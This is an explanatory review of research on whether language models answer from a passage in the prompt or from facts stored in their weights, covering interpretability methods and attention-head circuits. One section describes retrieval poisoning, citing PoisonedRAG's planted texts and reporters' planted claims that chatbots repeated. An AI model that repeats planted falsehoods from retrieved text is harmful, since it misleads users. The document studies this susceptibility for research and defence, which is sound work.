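# How language models choose between copying from context and recalling stored facts

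## Answering from the prompt and answering from the weights

A large language model can answer a factual question from its weights, the numbers that are adjusted during training and stay fixed afterwards, or from its prompt, the text it is given when it answers. Usually the two agree or only one contains an answer, but sometimes they contradict each other.

A model that normally completes "The capital of France is" with Paris may be shown a passage that says the capital is Lyon, then asked for the capital of France. Lyon is the context answer, the one in the passage, and Paris is the memory answer, the one the model gives without a passage. The model has to copy a token from the prompt to answer Lyon (context copying) and recall a fact stored in its weights to answer Paris (parametric recall). Researchers usually use "knowledge conflict" to mean this kind of clash between prompt and weights,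 but they sometimes also apply the term to passages that contradict one another or to stored facts that are inconsistent among themselves.

Experiments test this choice by putting a false statement in the prompt. *Memory vs. Context?* (Fouilhé, Asher and Muller, 2026) gives models the sentence "The capital of Poland is London" and then asks for Poland's capital. *Competition of Mechanisms* (Ortu, Jin and colleagues, 2024) tells a model that Google developed the iPhone, then starts the same sentence again and checks whether the model continues with Google or Apple.

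Neither the prompt nor the weights should always take precedence. Argentina's footballers were world champions from 2022 until Spain won the 2026 final, and Fouilhé and colleagues use this case to show why a model should often let the prompt override what it learned. The Lyon passage has the same form as a correct update about Spain, but it is false.

### Retrieval, and what a planted passage can do

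Outside the laboratory, such passages often come through retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a search component finds documents related to the user's question and the system adds them to the prompt. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (2020) introduced the name for a model that combines its weights with an outside store of text, which operators can replace as the world changes without retraining. A simpler version needs no special training. In *When Not to Trust Language Models* (2022), the researchers used an off-the-shelf search tool to fetch text from Wikipedia and added it to the question.

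This convenience also lets an attacker who gets a page into the store add text to the prompt without changing the model or the user's input. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) treats this as the field's central problem. The attack in *PoisonedRAG* (2024) succeeded at high rates on eight models with only five planted texts per question, in databases of roughly 2.7 to 8.8 million clean texts. The attacker controls the answer only if the model copies the planted text instead of recalling Paris from its weights.

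Live products repeat planted claims, some more often than others. In Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*, the reporter Thomas Germain describes how an article on one's own website can be enough to plant a claim. According to Futurism, ChatGPT repeated the claim from his invented page and Anthropic's Claude did not. In a larger test, reported in NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, asked 30 questions built on false narratives from China, Iran and Russia. Chatbots debunked about three-quarters of the narratives on average. Among the AI summaries that search engines display, Google's debunked most of the narratives, while Microsoft Bing's failed to debunk most of them.

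None of these cases cleanly measures the choice between Lyon and Paris. The products differ in their search engines as well as their models. More importantly, a model is unlikely to have a stored fact that contradicts an invented claim about hot dogs, and the narratives in the NPR test first appeared between December 2025 and July 2026, probably too late to be in many of the models' training data. The problem is even clearer in an experiment reported in *AI Search Tools Cited A Made-Up Concept Within A Week, Paper Finds* (Southern, 2026). Four AI search tools cited a concept that researchers had made up, so there was no stored answer for it to displace.

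Susceptibility is how often a model gives the false answer in a passage, counting only questions it answers correctly without the passage. Suppose a model answers 150 of 200 questions correctly on its own, and gives the false answer to 90 of those 150 when shown a false passage. Its susceptibility is 60%. If it also repeats the passage's answer on the other 50 questions, the rate over all 200 is 70%, but the extra ten points come from including questions the model could not answer on its own.

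Fouilhé and colleagues tested their models on prompts without conflicting information and found that the GPT-2 models, and the Pythia models of up to 2.8 billion parameters, recalled none of the book authors in the test set. These models almost never gave the true author when the prompt named a false one, but they couldn't recall the true author even without the false one. Models with at least 1.4 billion parameters recalled at least 85% of capital cities, so capitals are a fair test of whether those models favor the prompt or stored facts.

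Augenstein (2025), in *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge*, cautions that knowledge conflicts, in which the prompt contradicts what the model has stored, are rare in the text that real searches return, and that synthetic datasets exaggerate their effect. This is more reassuring about accidental conflicts than about deliberate ones, because attackers choose which text to plant.

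### What happens between the prompt and the answer

The models in these experiments are transformers, which first split their input into tokens (words or pieces of words). Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, for example, splits "Colosseum" into four tokens (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026, *PatchLens*). Ortu and colleagues kept only facts whose answer is a single token, so that they could compare the true and false answers by comparing two scores.

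Each token becomes a vector, a list of 768 numbers in GPT-2 small and 4,096 in Pythia-6.9B. This is the start of the residual stream, the running vector at each token position. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) compares it to an addressable memory that the model's components read from and write to. Writing here means adding. In the notation of Ortu and colleagues, with *l* for the number of the layer:

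*x*(*l*) = *x*(*l* − 1) + *a*(*l*) + *m*(*l*)

The stream after a layer equals the stream before it, plus the attention output *a*, plus the feed-forward output *m*. GPT-2 small has 12 layers and Pythia-6.9B has 32.

Attention carries information from one position to another. It consists of attention heads, 12 per layer in GPT-2 small and 32 per layer in Pythia-6.9B. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) separates two operations in each head. The first determines where the head reads from, by giving the current position and every earlier one a weight, with the weights adding up to one. The second determines what the head writes. It combines the vectors at those positions in proportion to their weights, multiplies the result by a matrix fixed in training, and adds the product to the stream at the current position. A head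 whose weight falls mostly on "Lyon" may well raise Lyon's score, but depending on the matrix, it can also lower it.

Attention heads cannot attend to later positions. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) points out that only the last position therefore has access to the entire prompt, and the model predicts its next token from that position. "Lyon" appears earlier in the prompt, so it can affect the answer only through attention.

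A feed-forward layer (many papers say MLP) transforms one position at a time. Ferrando and colleagues describe a common reading of it as a lookup table, in which the first of its two matrices detects patterns in the stream and the second supplies a vector to add for each pattern detected. That makes it an obvious candidate for where a model stores the link between France and Paris. But a recalled fact also seems to need attention heads to bring it to the last position, so copying and recall don't divide neatly between attention and feed-forward layers.

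After the final layer, the unembedding matrix converts the residual stream into a raw score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each logit and dividing each result by their sum.

### From a logit gap to a share of probability

That sum runs over some 50,000 tokens in GPT-2, but it cancels when one divides the probability of Lyon by the probability of Paris. Only the logit gap is left: the logit of the context answer minus the logit of the memory answer. Lyon is *e* to the power of the gap times as probable as Paris, and so

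context answer's share = 1 / (1 + *e*^(−gap))

If the logit is 14.0 for Lyon and 12.5 for Paris, the gap is +1.5. Lyon is then about 4.5 times as probable as Paris and has about 82% of their combined probability. If Lyon's logit were 12.0 instead, the gap would be −0.5 and Lyon's share would be about 38%. A gap of zero gives each answer half. Other tokens also take some of the total probability. If they take 40%, a gap of +1.5 gives Lyon an actual probability of about 49%.

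Researchers have good reason to use differences between logits instead of single logits. Ferrando and colleagues note that a logit has no absolute scale, so adding ten to every logit changes no probability. Fouilhé and colleagues subtract log-probabilities, which gives the same number at a single position because the softmax sum cancels.

One can also calculate how much each head and feed-forward layer contributes to the gap between Lyon's score and Paris's, because the final stream is the sum of everything the components wrote and the unembedding is linear. For example, a head might contribute +2.0 to the gap and a feed-forward layer −0.8. The model rescales the stream just before the unembedding, however, and the contributions add up to the gap only if one treats that rescaling as fixed. A head can also change what later layers write, and this calculation includes that effect in the later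 layers' contributions, not the head's.

Susceptibility is a coarser measure than the gap. If a model always outputs the highest-scoring token, and that token is either Lyon or Paris, it outputs Lyon whether the gap is +0.1 or +5. Two models can therefore have the same susceptibility even though one is far closer to changing its answers.

### Four ways of looking inside

Lincroft and colleagues sort the methods by whether the researcher only reads the model's internal state, as with the logit lens and probes, or alters it.

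The logit lens applies the unembedding at an intermediate layer. For example, one can take the stream at the last position after layer 10, skip the remaining layers, and read off the scores of Lyon and Paris. Repeating this at every layer shows how the gap between the two scores changes through the network. These readings are provisional, because later layers can overwrite the results of earlier ones. In a workshop that Lincroft and colleagues ran, a participant gave Llama-3.1-8B the pattern "man: woman, king: queen, actor: actress, pilot:" and found that "steward" ranked high at several intermediate layers, but the top token at the last layer was "co", presumably the start of "copilot". A model may also depend on information that never appears as a leading token. In some models the lens gives implausible readings, especially in early layers. *What do your logits know?* (2026) describes the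 tuned lens, a refinement that learns a correction to apply before the unembedding.

A probe is a small classifier trained on the model's internal vectors. For the French example, one could record the residual stream for a thousand prompts whose passage contradicts a known fact and a thousand whose passage does not, train the classifier to tell them apart, and test it on new prompts. High accuracy shows that the vectors contain the distinction, but not that the model uses it. Ferrando and colleagues stress that probe accuracy is a correlation. The probe may also have learned the task by itself. One check is to train it on randomised labels as well and see how far its accuracy falls.

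Ablation alters the model by setting a component's output to zero, or to its average over many prompts, and letting the rest of the computation run. If switching off one head moves the gap from +1.5 to −0.5, that head was causing the model to answer Lyon on this prompt. Zero can be a crude choice, since it may put the stream in a state that later layers do not normally receive. A small effect is also hard to interpret, because later components sometimes compensate for the missing one, which Ferrando and colleagues call self-repair. The head may therefore have mattered more than its removal suggests.

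Patching also replaces a component's activity, but with its activity on another prompt. Lincroft and colleagues illustrate it with "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The Colosseum is in". They run the model on each, then run the Colosseum prompt again with one internal vector taken from the Eiffel Tower run. If the answer changes from Rome to Paris, that vector was sufficient to cause the change in that setting. For the French case, the two prompts could contain passages that differ in only one word, Lyon or Paris. Patching a head between them tests only what the head does with that word, whereas ablation removes everything the head was doing.

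Ablation and patching can establish causes, while the logit lens and probes can establish only correlations. Even a causal result holds only for the prompts and replacement values that the researcher tried. A researcher can also turn a probe's result into a causal test by adding the direction it found to the residual stream and checking whether the answer changes.

### One model, and many

We can use these tools to study which heads and feed-forward layers in a single model raise the gap between Lyon and Paris, which lower it, and at what depth. Explaining one model's choice does not by itself explain why some models accept planted falsehoods more readily than others. If one model ends with a gap of +1.5 and another with −0.5, the second may copy more weakly, may have stored the fact more firmly, or may differ in some component that regulates copying and recall.

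Susceptibility may not be a fixed property of a model, as its size is. Fouilhé and colleagues tested 31 models and found wide differences between families, but they also found that rewording the question could shift Qwen3-14B's rate of answering from memory by up to 95 percentage points. Any comparison between models therefore has to use the same wording, and the result may hold only for that wording.

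Ablation and patching also require a model whose internal activity researchers can change, so nearly all the internal evidence comes from models with openly published weights and at most about 10 billion parameters. Ortu and colleagues, for instance, worked on GPT-2 small and Pythia-6.9B. Most of the commercial chatbots in the NPR test, whose differences prompted the question, are closed to this kind of experiment.

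## Behavioural tests that set a passage against a known fact

A behavioural test prompts a model with a passage that contradicts a fact the model has stored, then records the reply. Anyone who can send a prompt can run one, even on a closed commercial chatbot. Studies of a model's internals start from the same kind of prompt, so a badly designed prompt can make their results misleading too.

### Building and scoring an item

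The researcher first asks the model for the capital of France without a passage and drops the question unless the model answers Paris. The researcher then writes a false answer of the same type (another city, such as Lyon, not a person or a date) into a passage and asks again with the passage included. Lyon counts as a context answer and Paris as a memory answer. Any other reply, such as a refusal, counts as neither.

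One correct reply is weak evidence that a model knows a fact. In *Task Matters*, Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025) accept an answer as the model's own only if the model gives it under several paraphrased prompts and rejects the alternative. In *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023) had each model write a short supporting text along with its answer. They then showed the model its own text and dropped the question if the answer changed. On PopQA, a set of about 14,000 questions about people, places and works, Llama2-70B changed 2.3% of its answers and Vicuna-33B changed 16.6%.

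Xie and colleagues also kept questions that a model got wrong, because wrong answers come from the weights too. For those questions, the passage gave the true answer. In one item, the model answered from memory that Martin Ransohoff produced *The Cardinal*, and the passage correctly named Otto Preminger. A model that copies from this passage improves its answer, so a high rate of context answers in their data does not by itself show high susceptibility.

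The simplest score is the share of context answers. Xie and colleagues instead use the memorization ratio from *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering* (Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues, 2021), which divides the number of memory answers by the combined number of memory and context answers. Because this ratio ignores replies that match neither, it can rise even when the model gives the memory answer no more often. For example, if 100 replies contain 20 memory answers, 60 context answers and 20 others, the ratio is 25%. If the context answers fall to 20 and the others rise to 60, the ratio doubles to 50%.

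Researchers who can read a model's output scores can use two finer measures, the logit gap and the probability difference. Each subtracts the memory answer's value from the context answer's. With a logit gap of +1.5, the probability difference is about 0.64 if the two answers, Lyon and Paris, share all the probability, but only 0.38 if other tokens take 40% of it. The logit gap alone therefore can't show whether the model is likely to output something other than these two answers.

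### The prompts behind the internal studies

Three datasets recur in studies of model internals. Researchers who edit the facts stored in a model's weights compiled CounterFact, which pairs each statement with a true and a false completion, as in the iPhone prompt with Apple and Google. World-capital sets cover only about 200 countries and a single relation, usually in a single sentence pattern. A mechanism that handles capitals may not handle book authors. ParaConflict, from *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models* (Li, Chen and Tong, 2025), presents the same false fact both as one bare sentence (a substitution conflict) and as a fluent supporting passage (a coherent conflict).

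The word "substitution" can mislead here because Longpre and colleagues also use it for their method, which takes a real passage and swaps the answer wherever it appears. Unlike a bare sentence, the rest of such a passage still contains clues to the original answer.

Studies of model internals usually keep only one-token answers, which excludes many full names of people and places. They also tend to use a forced template, which is a sentence that stops just before the answer. This leaves the model little room to object to the passage or mention both answers. The study of 31 models found that the template's wording can also change the outcome.

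Longer replies are more natural but harder to score. Longpre and colleagues required an exact match, so when the stored answer was "the Houston Astros", the reply "the astros" counted as neither the stored answer nor the context answer. Xie and colleagues avoided this problem by making the model choose among the memory answer, the context answer and "uncertain". Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, searched free replies for matching strings of at least six characters, which can miss short surnames.

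### Edited passages and fluent ones

Longpre and colleagues tested T5, a family of text-generating models with 60 million to 11 billion parameters, after training it to answer questions from retrieved passages. One altered passage states that the United States declared war on Taiwan in 1917. The model still answered Germany when asked whom the country fought in the First World War. Models trained on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, answered from memory in up to 20% of cases, and models trained on the news dataset NewsQA did so in up to 75%.

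Larger models relied more on memory. On questions whose answers had appeared in training, the memorization ratio rose from under 15% in the smallest T5 to at least 50% in the largest. Models trained on poorly matched passages also answered from memory more often, presumably because they had learned that the passage often didn't contain the answer. When Longpre and colleagues mixed altered passages into the training data, the ratio on the training questions fell from 29.5% to 2.6%.

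However, they counted only questions that the model had answered correctly from the *unaltered* passage. Unlike asking without a passage, this filter doesn't show that the model had stored the answer, since it may have read it in the passage. On questions whose answers never appeared in the training set, the ratio was only 1.5% even before the extra training, and in many of those cases the model may have had no stored answer to override.

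Xie and colleagues gave the same eight models both edited passages and fluent ones. ChatGPT still answered Washington D.C. after reading an edited passage that said "London, USA's capital, has the Washington Monument". ChatGPT wrote the fluent passages from scratch to support the false answer. After reading these, the models mostly gave the false answer, including models that had answered from memory when shown the edited text.

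Coherence is a plausible explanation, but the fluent passages could also repeat the false answer and invent evidence for it. One passage calls Néma the capital of France, cites an official government website and mentions a royal palace. In a further test, Xie and colleagues gave ChatGPT one passage supporting the context answer and one supporting the memory answer, and it chose the context answer 56.7% of the time. When they reduced the passage for the context answer to just the answer, the figure fell to 18.8%. Reducing the passage for the memory answer in the same way made almost no difference.

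Prompts with passages supporting both answers are realistic. Liu, Ning and colleagues (2024), in *Open Domain Question Answering with Conflicting Contexts*, found that Google returned conflicting answers for about 25% of unambiguous questions. But these prompts make mechanisms harder to study, because the memory answer is also in the prompt and the model can produce it by copying.

### An attempt to reconcile the results

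Jeripity Venkata presents the two papers as contradictory, with models keeping the memory answer about 47% of the time in Longpre and colleagues' tests and following the passage about 96% of the time in Xie and colleagues'. Neither figure is a general rate. Longpre and colleagues give no overall 47% in their text, only the ranges above. The 96% matches a single condition in Xie and colleagues' tests, in which ChatGPT answered PopQA questions with two passages supporting the context answer. The other seven models ranged from about 84% to 98% in that condition. On StrategyQA, a set of true-or-false questions that require several reasoning steps, the range was 55% to 97%. All these rates exclude "uncertain" replies.

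There is still a real difference to explain, and Jeripity Venkata's proposal is that the experiments studied three separate situations, or regimes:

- A single document appears without any reminder of what the model knows. The quality of the document decides the outcome.
- The document competes with a stored answer that the prompt has already brought into play. What matters most is how well the model knows the fact, with monthly Wikipedia page views as the measure.
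- The instructions tell the model which source to use, and this overrides the rest.

The tests used 450 PopQA questions and five models. In the single-document test, one false sentence preceded the question. In the two-turn test, the model's earlier answer appeared as its previous reply, and the user then wrote that a new source contradicted that answer and gave the false sentence. A smaller test on 100 questions included an instruction for the model to use its own knowledge and a warning that the document might contain errors.

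| Model | Context answers, document alone | Context answers, after the model's own answer | Context answers, told to use own knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99% | 85% | 5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 98% | 84% | 5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 98% | 96% | 6% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 85% | 73% | 41% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96% | 53% | 63% |

The last column counts all 100 questions. Jeripity Venkata's headline figures for that test, which range from 6% to 71%, leave out replies that matched neither answer. Gemini's headline figure is 11.8%, which implies that about half of its replies matched neither.

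Under the framework, a subject's popularity should make little difference when the model is given only the document. This held for four models, but Llama's share of answers taken from the context fell from 95% on obscure subjects to 72% on popular ones. Jeripity Venkata attributes the drop to some absurd false answers (such as an Assyrian king as the father of the American senator Rand Paul) and, in most cases, to facts that Llama had stored firmly. The second explanation conflicts with the framework, under which firmly stored facts should not dominate in this condition.

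Jeripity Venkata acknowledges that the claim about document quality went untested because every document was one assertive sentence. Most of the models followed these sentences almost every time, though they gave no supporting detail. Together with the Washington example, this suggests that a document doesn't need fluent support when it is the only one, and that models were less likely to follow the edited passages because those still contained clues to the original answer. This inference is tentative because the comparison spans several years of model development.

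In the two-turn test, popularity did matter. GPT-5.5 gave the context's answer 95% of the time for obscure subjects and 71% for popular ones. (The paper's discussion of safety wrongly gives the 95% figure for well-known facts.) Three other models showed a similar drop, but Gemini's was too small to be robust. This is the framework's best result, but two problems complicate it. The questions were not limited to facts the models knew (accuracy without a document ranged from 40% to 62%), so part of the effect may just reflect whether the model knew the fact. The model's earlier answer was also in the prompt, so the model could have copied it or kept it for consistency.

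Jeripity Venkata tried to create the same competition in a single turn with a prompt that began "You said" and then quoted the model's answer, but Claude, GPT-5.5 and Gemini still gave the context answer at least 94% of the time. Jeripity Venkata then suggests that such prompts may belong to the single-document regime. If the result decides which regime a prompt belongs to, no result could show that the framework is wrong. The framework does make a testable prediction about popularity once a model has committed to an answer. Its explanation of the disagreement between the two older papers mostly restates what Xie and colleagues had already shown by testing both kinds of passage.

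Augenstein reports experiments in which context changed models' answers more easily for facts that never change than for facts that change over time or are in dispute. A fact's changeability predicted resistance to the context better than its popularity did in those experiments. Jeripity Venkata found the reverse on PopQA, where the number of Wikidata edits, a proxy for changeability, had no detectable effect. But those counts included edits to everything recorded about a subject, not just the fact in the question, and most PopQA facts are stable.

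### The task changes the outcome

Sun and colleagues held the facts constant and varied the task. They tested GPT-5.2 and five open-weight models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. In different prompts, they asked the model to extract a sentence from the passage, answer from the passage alone, answer from its own knowledge, or give both views. In others, they supplied two conflicting passages without saying which to prefer.

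Conflict between the passage and the model's stored answer had little effect on extraction, but it lowered accuracy on the other tasks, even when the instructions named the source to use. When told to answer from its own knowledge, GPT-5.2 scored 89.2% when the passage agreed with it, 33.7% when the passage made a plausible contradictory claim, and 71.8% when the contradictory claim was implausible. When told to use only the passage, it scored about 31 points lower with an implausible contradictory passage than with one that agreed with its stored answer.

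The 33.7% that Sun and colleagues report for GPT-5.2 is much higher than the 5% that Jeripity Venkata reports for GPT-5.5 under a similar instruction. The two tests used different materials as well as different models. Jeripity Venkata used a bare false sentence and an explicit warning about errors. Sun and colleagues took their plausible passages from datasets of questions with more than one acceptable answer, so a model that changed its answer was often moving to another defensible one. Their figure therefore shows how poorly GPT-5.2 followed its instructions more than how readily it would accept a planted falsehood.

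### The same answer from different causes

Any account of the mechanism has to explain why leftover clues in a passage make the memory answer more likely, why popular facts are often harder to override, and why an instruction can reverse the result. We can't tell from the replies alone whether each effect works through copying, recall or both. For example, the larger T5 models may have given more memory answers because they recalled facts more strongly or because they copied more weakly.

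Suppose that in one model copying adds 4.0 to the logit gap between Lyon and Paris and recall subtracts 2.5, while in another copying adds 2.0 and recall subtracts 0.5. Both models have a gap of +1.5 and answer Lyon, so any score based on the reply or the gap would be the same for both. If a researcher could halve copying's contribution in each, the first model would have a gap of −0.5 and switch to Paris, while the second would have a gap of +0.5 and still answer Lyon.

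## Experiments on recall and copying separately

The simplest way to separate copying from recall is to use prompts in which only one of them can produce the answer. For example, a model can only use recall to complete "The capital of France is" when it has no passage to read, and can only use copying to answer a question about an invented detail in a document. Much of what researchers know about the two processes comes from prompts like these. Because the prompts contain no knowledge conflict, the results describe how each process works when the other offers no competing answer.

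### Recalling a fact

In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) looked for where a fact becomes available inside GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers and 1.5 billion parameters. Their method, causal tracing, is a form of patching that runs the same prompt three times.

In the first run, the model reads "The Space Needle is in downtown" and predicts Seattle, and the researchers record its internal vectors. In the second, they add random noise to the vectors for "The Space Needle" before the first layer, which makes Seattle less probable. In the third, they keep the noise but restore one vector, at one position and one layer, to its value from the first run. If Seattle becomes more probable again, that vector carried information that the noise had destroyed.

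The total effect is the drop in probability that the noise causes, and the indirect effect of a vector is how much of that drop restoring the vector recovers. For example, if Seattle has a probability of 70% in the first run, 10% in the second and 35% in the third, the total effect is 60 points and the indirect effect is 25. Averaged over 1,000 factual statements, the total effect was 18.6 points, and restoring the residual stream at layer 15 on the last token of the subject recovered 8.7 of them.

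Late layers at the end of the prompt also mattered, as expected, since the model makes its prediction there. The early site on the subject's last token was a new finding. Restoring only the feed-forward layers' output at that site recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention. Meng and colleagues proposed that feed-forward layers in the middle of the model recall stored information about the subject, and that attention later copies the result to the last position.

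Researchers tested whether feed-forward layers store facts by changing the weights of one such layer so that the model would place the Space Needle in Paris. Such edits worked on 99.8% of the facts in one test set. This shows that a single layer can hold a fact, but not that the original fact was stored only there.

Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, studied how information moves between positions when a model recalls a fact. Their method, attention knockout, sets attention weights to zero in a window of neighbouring layers so that the last position cannot attend to chosen earlier positions. If this makes the right answer less probable, the model relied on that link in those layers. They tested GPT-2 XL and the six-billion-parameter GPT-J, each on about 1,200 CounterFact prompts that the model completed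 correctly.

Blocking the subject in the middle and upper layers cut the probability of the right answer by up to 60%. Blocking the rest of the prompt, which states the relation, cut it by 35% to 45%, and this effect peaked in earlier layers. The last position apparently receives information about the relation first and about the subject afterwards.

By that point, the subject's position holds much more information than the answer. Geva and colleagues applied the logit lens to the last token of "Iron Man" in GPT-2 XL and found Marvel, Ultron and Stark among the top tokens. In the upper layers, close to half of the top 50 tokens for a typical subject also appeared in Wikipedia paragraphs about it. The share was 4.1% in GPT-2 XL and 11.5% in GPT-J for the average of the subject's input vectors. They then switched off feed-forward or attention output in ten consecutive layers at a time, and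 found that early feed-forward layers supply most of these associations.

For the capital of France, the pathway would work like this:

1. Early feed-forward layers add associations such as Paris, French and Europe to the residual stream at "France".
2. Attention brings the relation, "capital", to the last position.
3. Later attention heads at the last position read from "France" and write Paris.

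The heads in the third step move information, and their own weights also often encode links between subjects and attributes. Geva and colleagues saw this kind of extraction in about 70% of predictions, so the pathway may not describe the rest.

Feed-forward layers may not play the same role in recall in every model family. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) reports that in Qwen-based models, early attention layers contribute more to recall than feed-forward layers do at the subject's last token. A comparison that measures only feed-forward layers could therefore underestimate a Qwen model's recall.

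### Copying a repeated pattern

If a text contains A followed by B, and A appears again, an induction head raises the score of B. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) attributes this behaviour to a pair of attention heads in different layers. The earlier head writes information about each token into the next position, so B's position contains information about A. When A appears again, the later head uses this information to locate B and raise its score. A and B don't need to have occurred together in training, so the same heads can copy true statements, false statements or nonsense.

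*A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) tested how much models depend on induction heads when they learn artificial token sequences from the prompt. With all of these heads switched off, models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters performed at chance. A model with 3 billion parameters did much worse than before but stayed above chance. Switching off the same number of other heads made little or no difference.

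Many prompts in conflict research, such as "The capital of France is Lyon. The capital of France is", end by repeating the words that came just before the false answer. The iPhone prompt that Ortu and colleagues used has the same structure. A retrieved article that mentions Lyon once, in different words from the question, gives an induction head much less to match, so experiments with repeated sentences may overstate how much models rely on induction when they copy from real passages.

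### Finding an answer in a long text

In *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024) looked for heads that copy from long documents. They used the needle-in-a-haystack test, which hides a short sentence (the needle) in a long, unrelated text and then asks about it. One needle names having a sandwich in Dolores Park when it's sunny as San Francisco's best activity. They checked that the models could not answer from stored facts, so a correct answer had to come from the text.

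A head's retrieval score is the share of the needle's tokens that it copies. A head counts as copying a token if its largest attention weight is on that token in the needle when the model outputs the same token. Wu and colleagues averaged each head's score over about 600 tests per model, with texts of 1,000 to 50,000 tokens, and classed heads that averaged above 0.1 as retrieval heads.

The experiments covered Llama, Yi, Qwen and Mistral models, ranging from about 6 billion parameters to 34 billion for the largest dense model. Only about 3% to 6% of heads passed the threshold to count as retrieval heads, and 45% to 73% scored zero. Ablating the top 50 retrieval heads pushed every model's needle score below 50 out of 100, while ablating random heads lowered it far less. With some of the retrieval heads ablated, a model might mention the sandwich but leave out Dolores Park. With all of them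 ablated, it recommended the Golden Gate Bridge, a reasonable answer for San Francisco that presumably came from the weights.

Ablating retrieval heads in Mistral-7B-Instruct also lowered its scores on questions about recent news articles, by up to 23.1%. It barely affected knowledge and mathematics questions that the model answered without writing out its reasoning. This is good evidence that copying depends on some components that recall does not. Wu and colleagues did not run the reverse experiment of disabling recall and checking whether copying still works.

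Retrieval scores for individual heads were very similar in base models and their instruct versions, with correlations above 0.8. If an instruct model is more or less susceptible than its base model, a new set of copying heads is therefore unlikely to be the reason. The same heads could still affect the answer more or less strongly.

The retrieval score can miss a head that reads the right passage without attending to the exact token the model is about to output. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Query-Focused Retrieval Heads Improve Long-Context Reasoning and Re-ranking*, instead measured how much attention each head directs from the words of the question to the relevant document. They needed only 70 examples from a realistic question-answering dataset to choose their heads.

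In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, only 8 of the top 32 heads on this measure were also among the top 32 retrieval heads. Ablating the query-focused heads caused almost complete failure on the needle test, although Zhang and colleagues had selected them on a different task. Ablating the same number of retrieval heads did much less damage. The model may therefore do much of its reading while it processes the question, before it outputs any of the answer. If so, the context heads in studies of conflict, which directly raise the score of the context answer, may perform only the last step.

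Models also differ in how concentrated retrieval is among their heads. Ma and Okazaki (2026), in *From Interpretability to Performance*, found it concentrated in a few heads in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and more dispersed in Qwen3-8B and Olmo-3-7B-Instruct. They trained each model to prefer its normal replies to those it gave with its retrieval heads switched off. On long texts, Llama improved the most. Ma and Okazaki think the others improved less because their remaining heads compensated for the ones switched off, which made the two sets of replies more alike. The same compensation would reduce the effect of ablating heads in a model that copies just as readily as Llama, so the size of that effect is not a reliable way to tell which of two models copies more.

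### The boost that any token receives

Niu, Yuan and colleagues (2025) found in *Llama See, Llama Do* that a model gives a higher logit to any token that has already appeared in the prompt, even a random one. Some copying therefore needs neither a repeated pattern nor a relevant passage. They call this effect contextual entrainment, and the meaning of the text also influences it. In a conflict prompt, the logit for Lyon should rise just because the word appears, whatever the passage claims about it. Likewise, a passage that mentions Paris only to deny that it is the capital should raise the logit for Paris.

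Niu and colleagues also found heads whose ablation reduces the effect, and argued that these heads are largely specific to a task or relation, such as a country and its capital. Zheng and Shi (2026), in *From Relation-Specific Heads to Shared Interventions*, tested that claim on 19 relations, mainly in Llama-3.1-8B. A typical prompt is "The capital of Japan is Tokyo. The capital of China is". The first sentence is true, so there is no knowledge conflict, but it raises the probability of Tokyo relative to Beijing.

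For each relation, Zheng and Shi searched 1,024 heads for the 80 whose ablation best restored the correct answer's lead. They also ran one search over a mixture of all the relations. Recovery is the fraction of the lost lead that the ablation restores. If the extra sentence shrinks Beijing's lead over Tokyo by 2.0 logits and an ablation adds 1.0 back, the recovery is 0.5. Values above 1 mean that the ablation overcorrected. Average recovery was 1.46 for the mixed set and 1.40 for the sets tailored to each relation. A set found for one relation worked best on that relation, less well on related ones and worst on unrelated ones. Zheng and Shi conclude that the effect has a core shared across relations, along with parts that depend on the relation.

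Of the 80 heads in the mixed set, 75 also appear in at least one of the 19 single-relation sets. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because 19 random sets of that size would be expected to contain about 63 of the 80. The average overlap is more convincing, since the mixed set shares about 33 heads with a single-relation set on average, compared with about 6 expected by chance. Zheng and Shi found the same pattern in Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B.

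They also tested how the ablations affected ordinary recall, using factual prompts with no distracting sentence. Before ablation, the right answer was among Llama's top three tokens 82.9% of the time. This rose to 84.1% with the mixed set of heads ablated and fell to about 72% with the set for capitals ablated. The search on a single relation had apparently picked up heads needed for recall as well as heads that copy.

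### Text that disturbs without offering an answer

In Zheng and Shi's prompts, the extra sentence promotes a rival answer. Kukreja, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *The Intrusion Pathway*, studied text that contains no rival. In their main example, a sentence about computers performing mathematical simulations lowers Berlin's logit by 2.3 when it precedes the question, compared with 2.6 for "The capital of Germany is Munich".

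The first sentence presumably also raises Munich's logit, so the two sentences may not make Berlin equally unlikely. But if a sentence about computers can lower Berlin's logit, a drop in the logit of the memory answer doesn't prove that a model has adopted a passage's claim.

Kukreja and colleagues traced the effect in five base models (Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B, Qwen2.5-7B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-2 XL). The first step of recall still worked, with feed-forward layers enriching "Germany" about as much as without the extra text, but they also enriched the irrelevant words. Some heads then carried the irrelevant words to the last position. The researchers call this parroting, meaning copying that doesn't need a repeated cue. The same heads can also do induction. When the researchers removed the cue from a repeated pattern, these heads kept only 7% to 26% of their contribution to the copied token.

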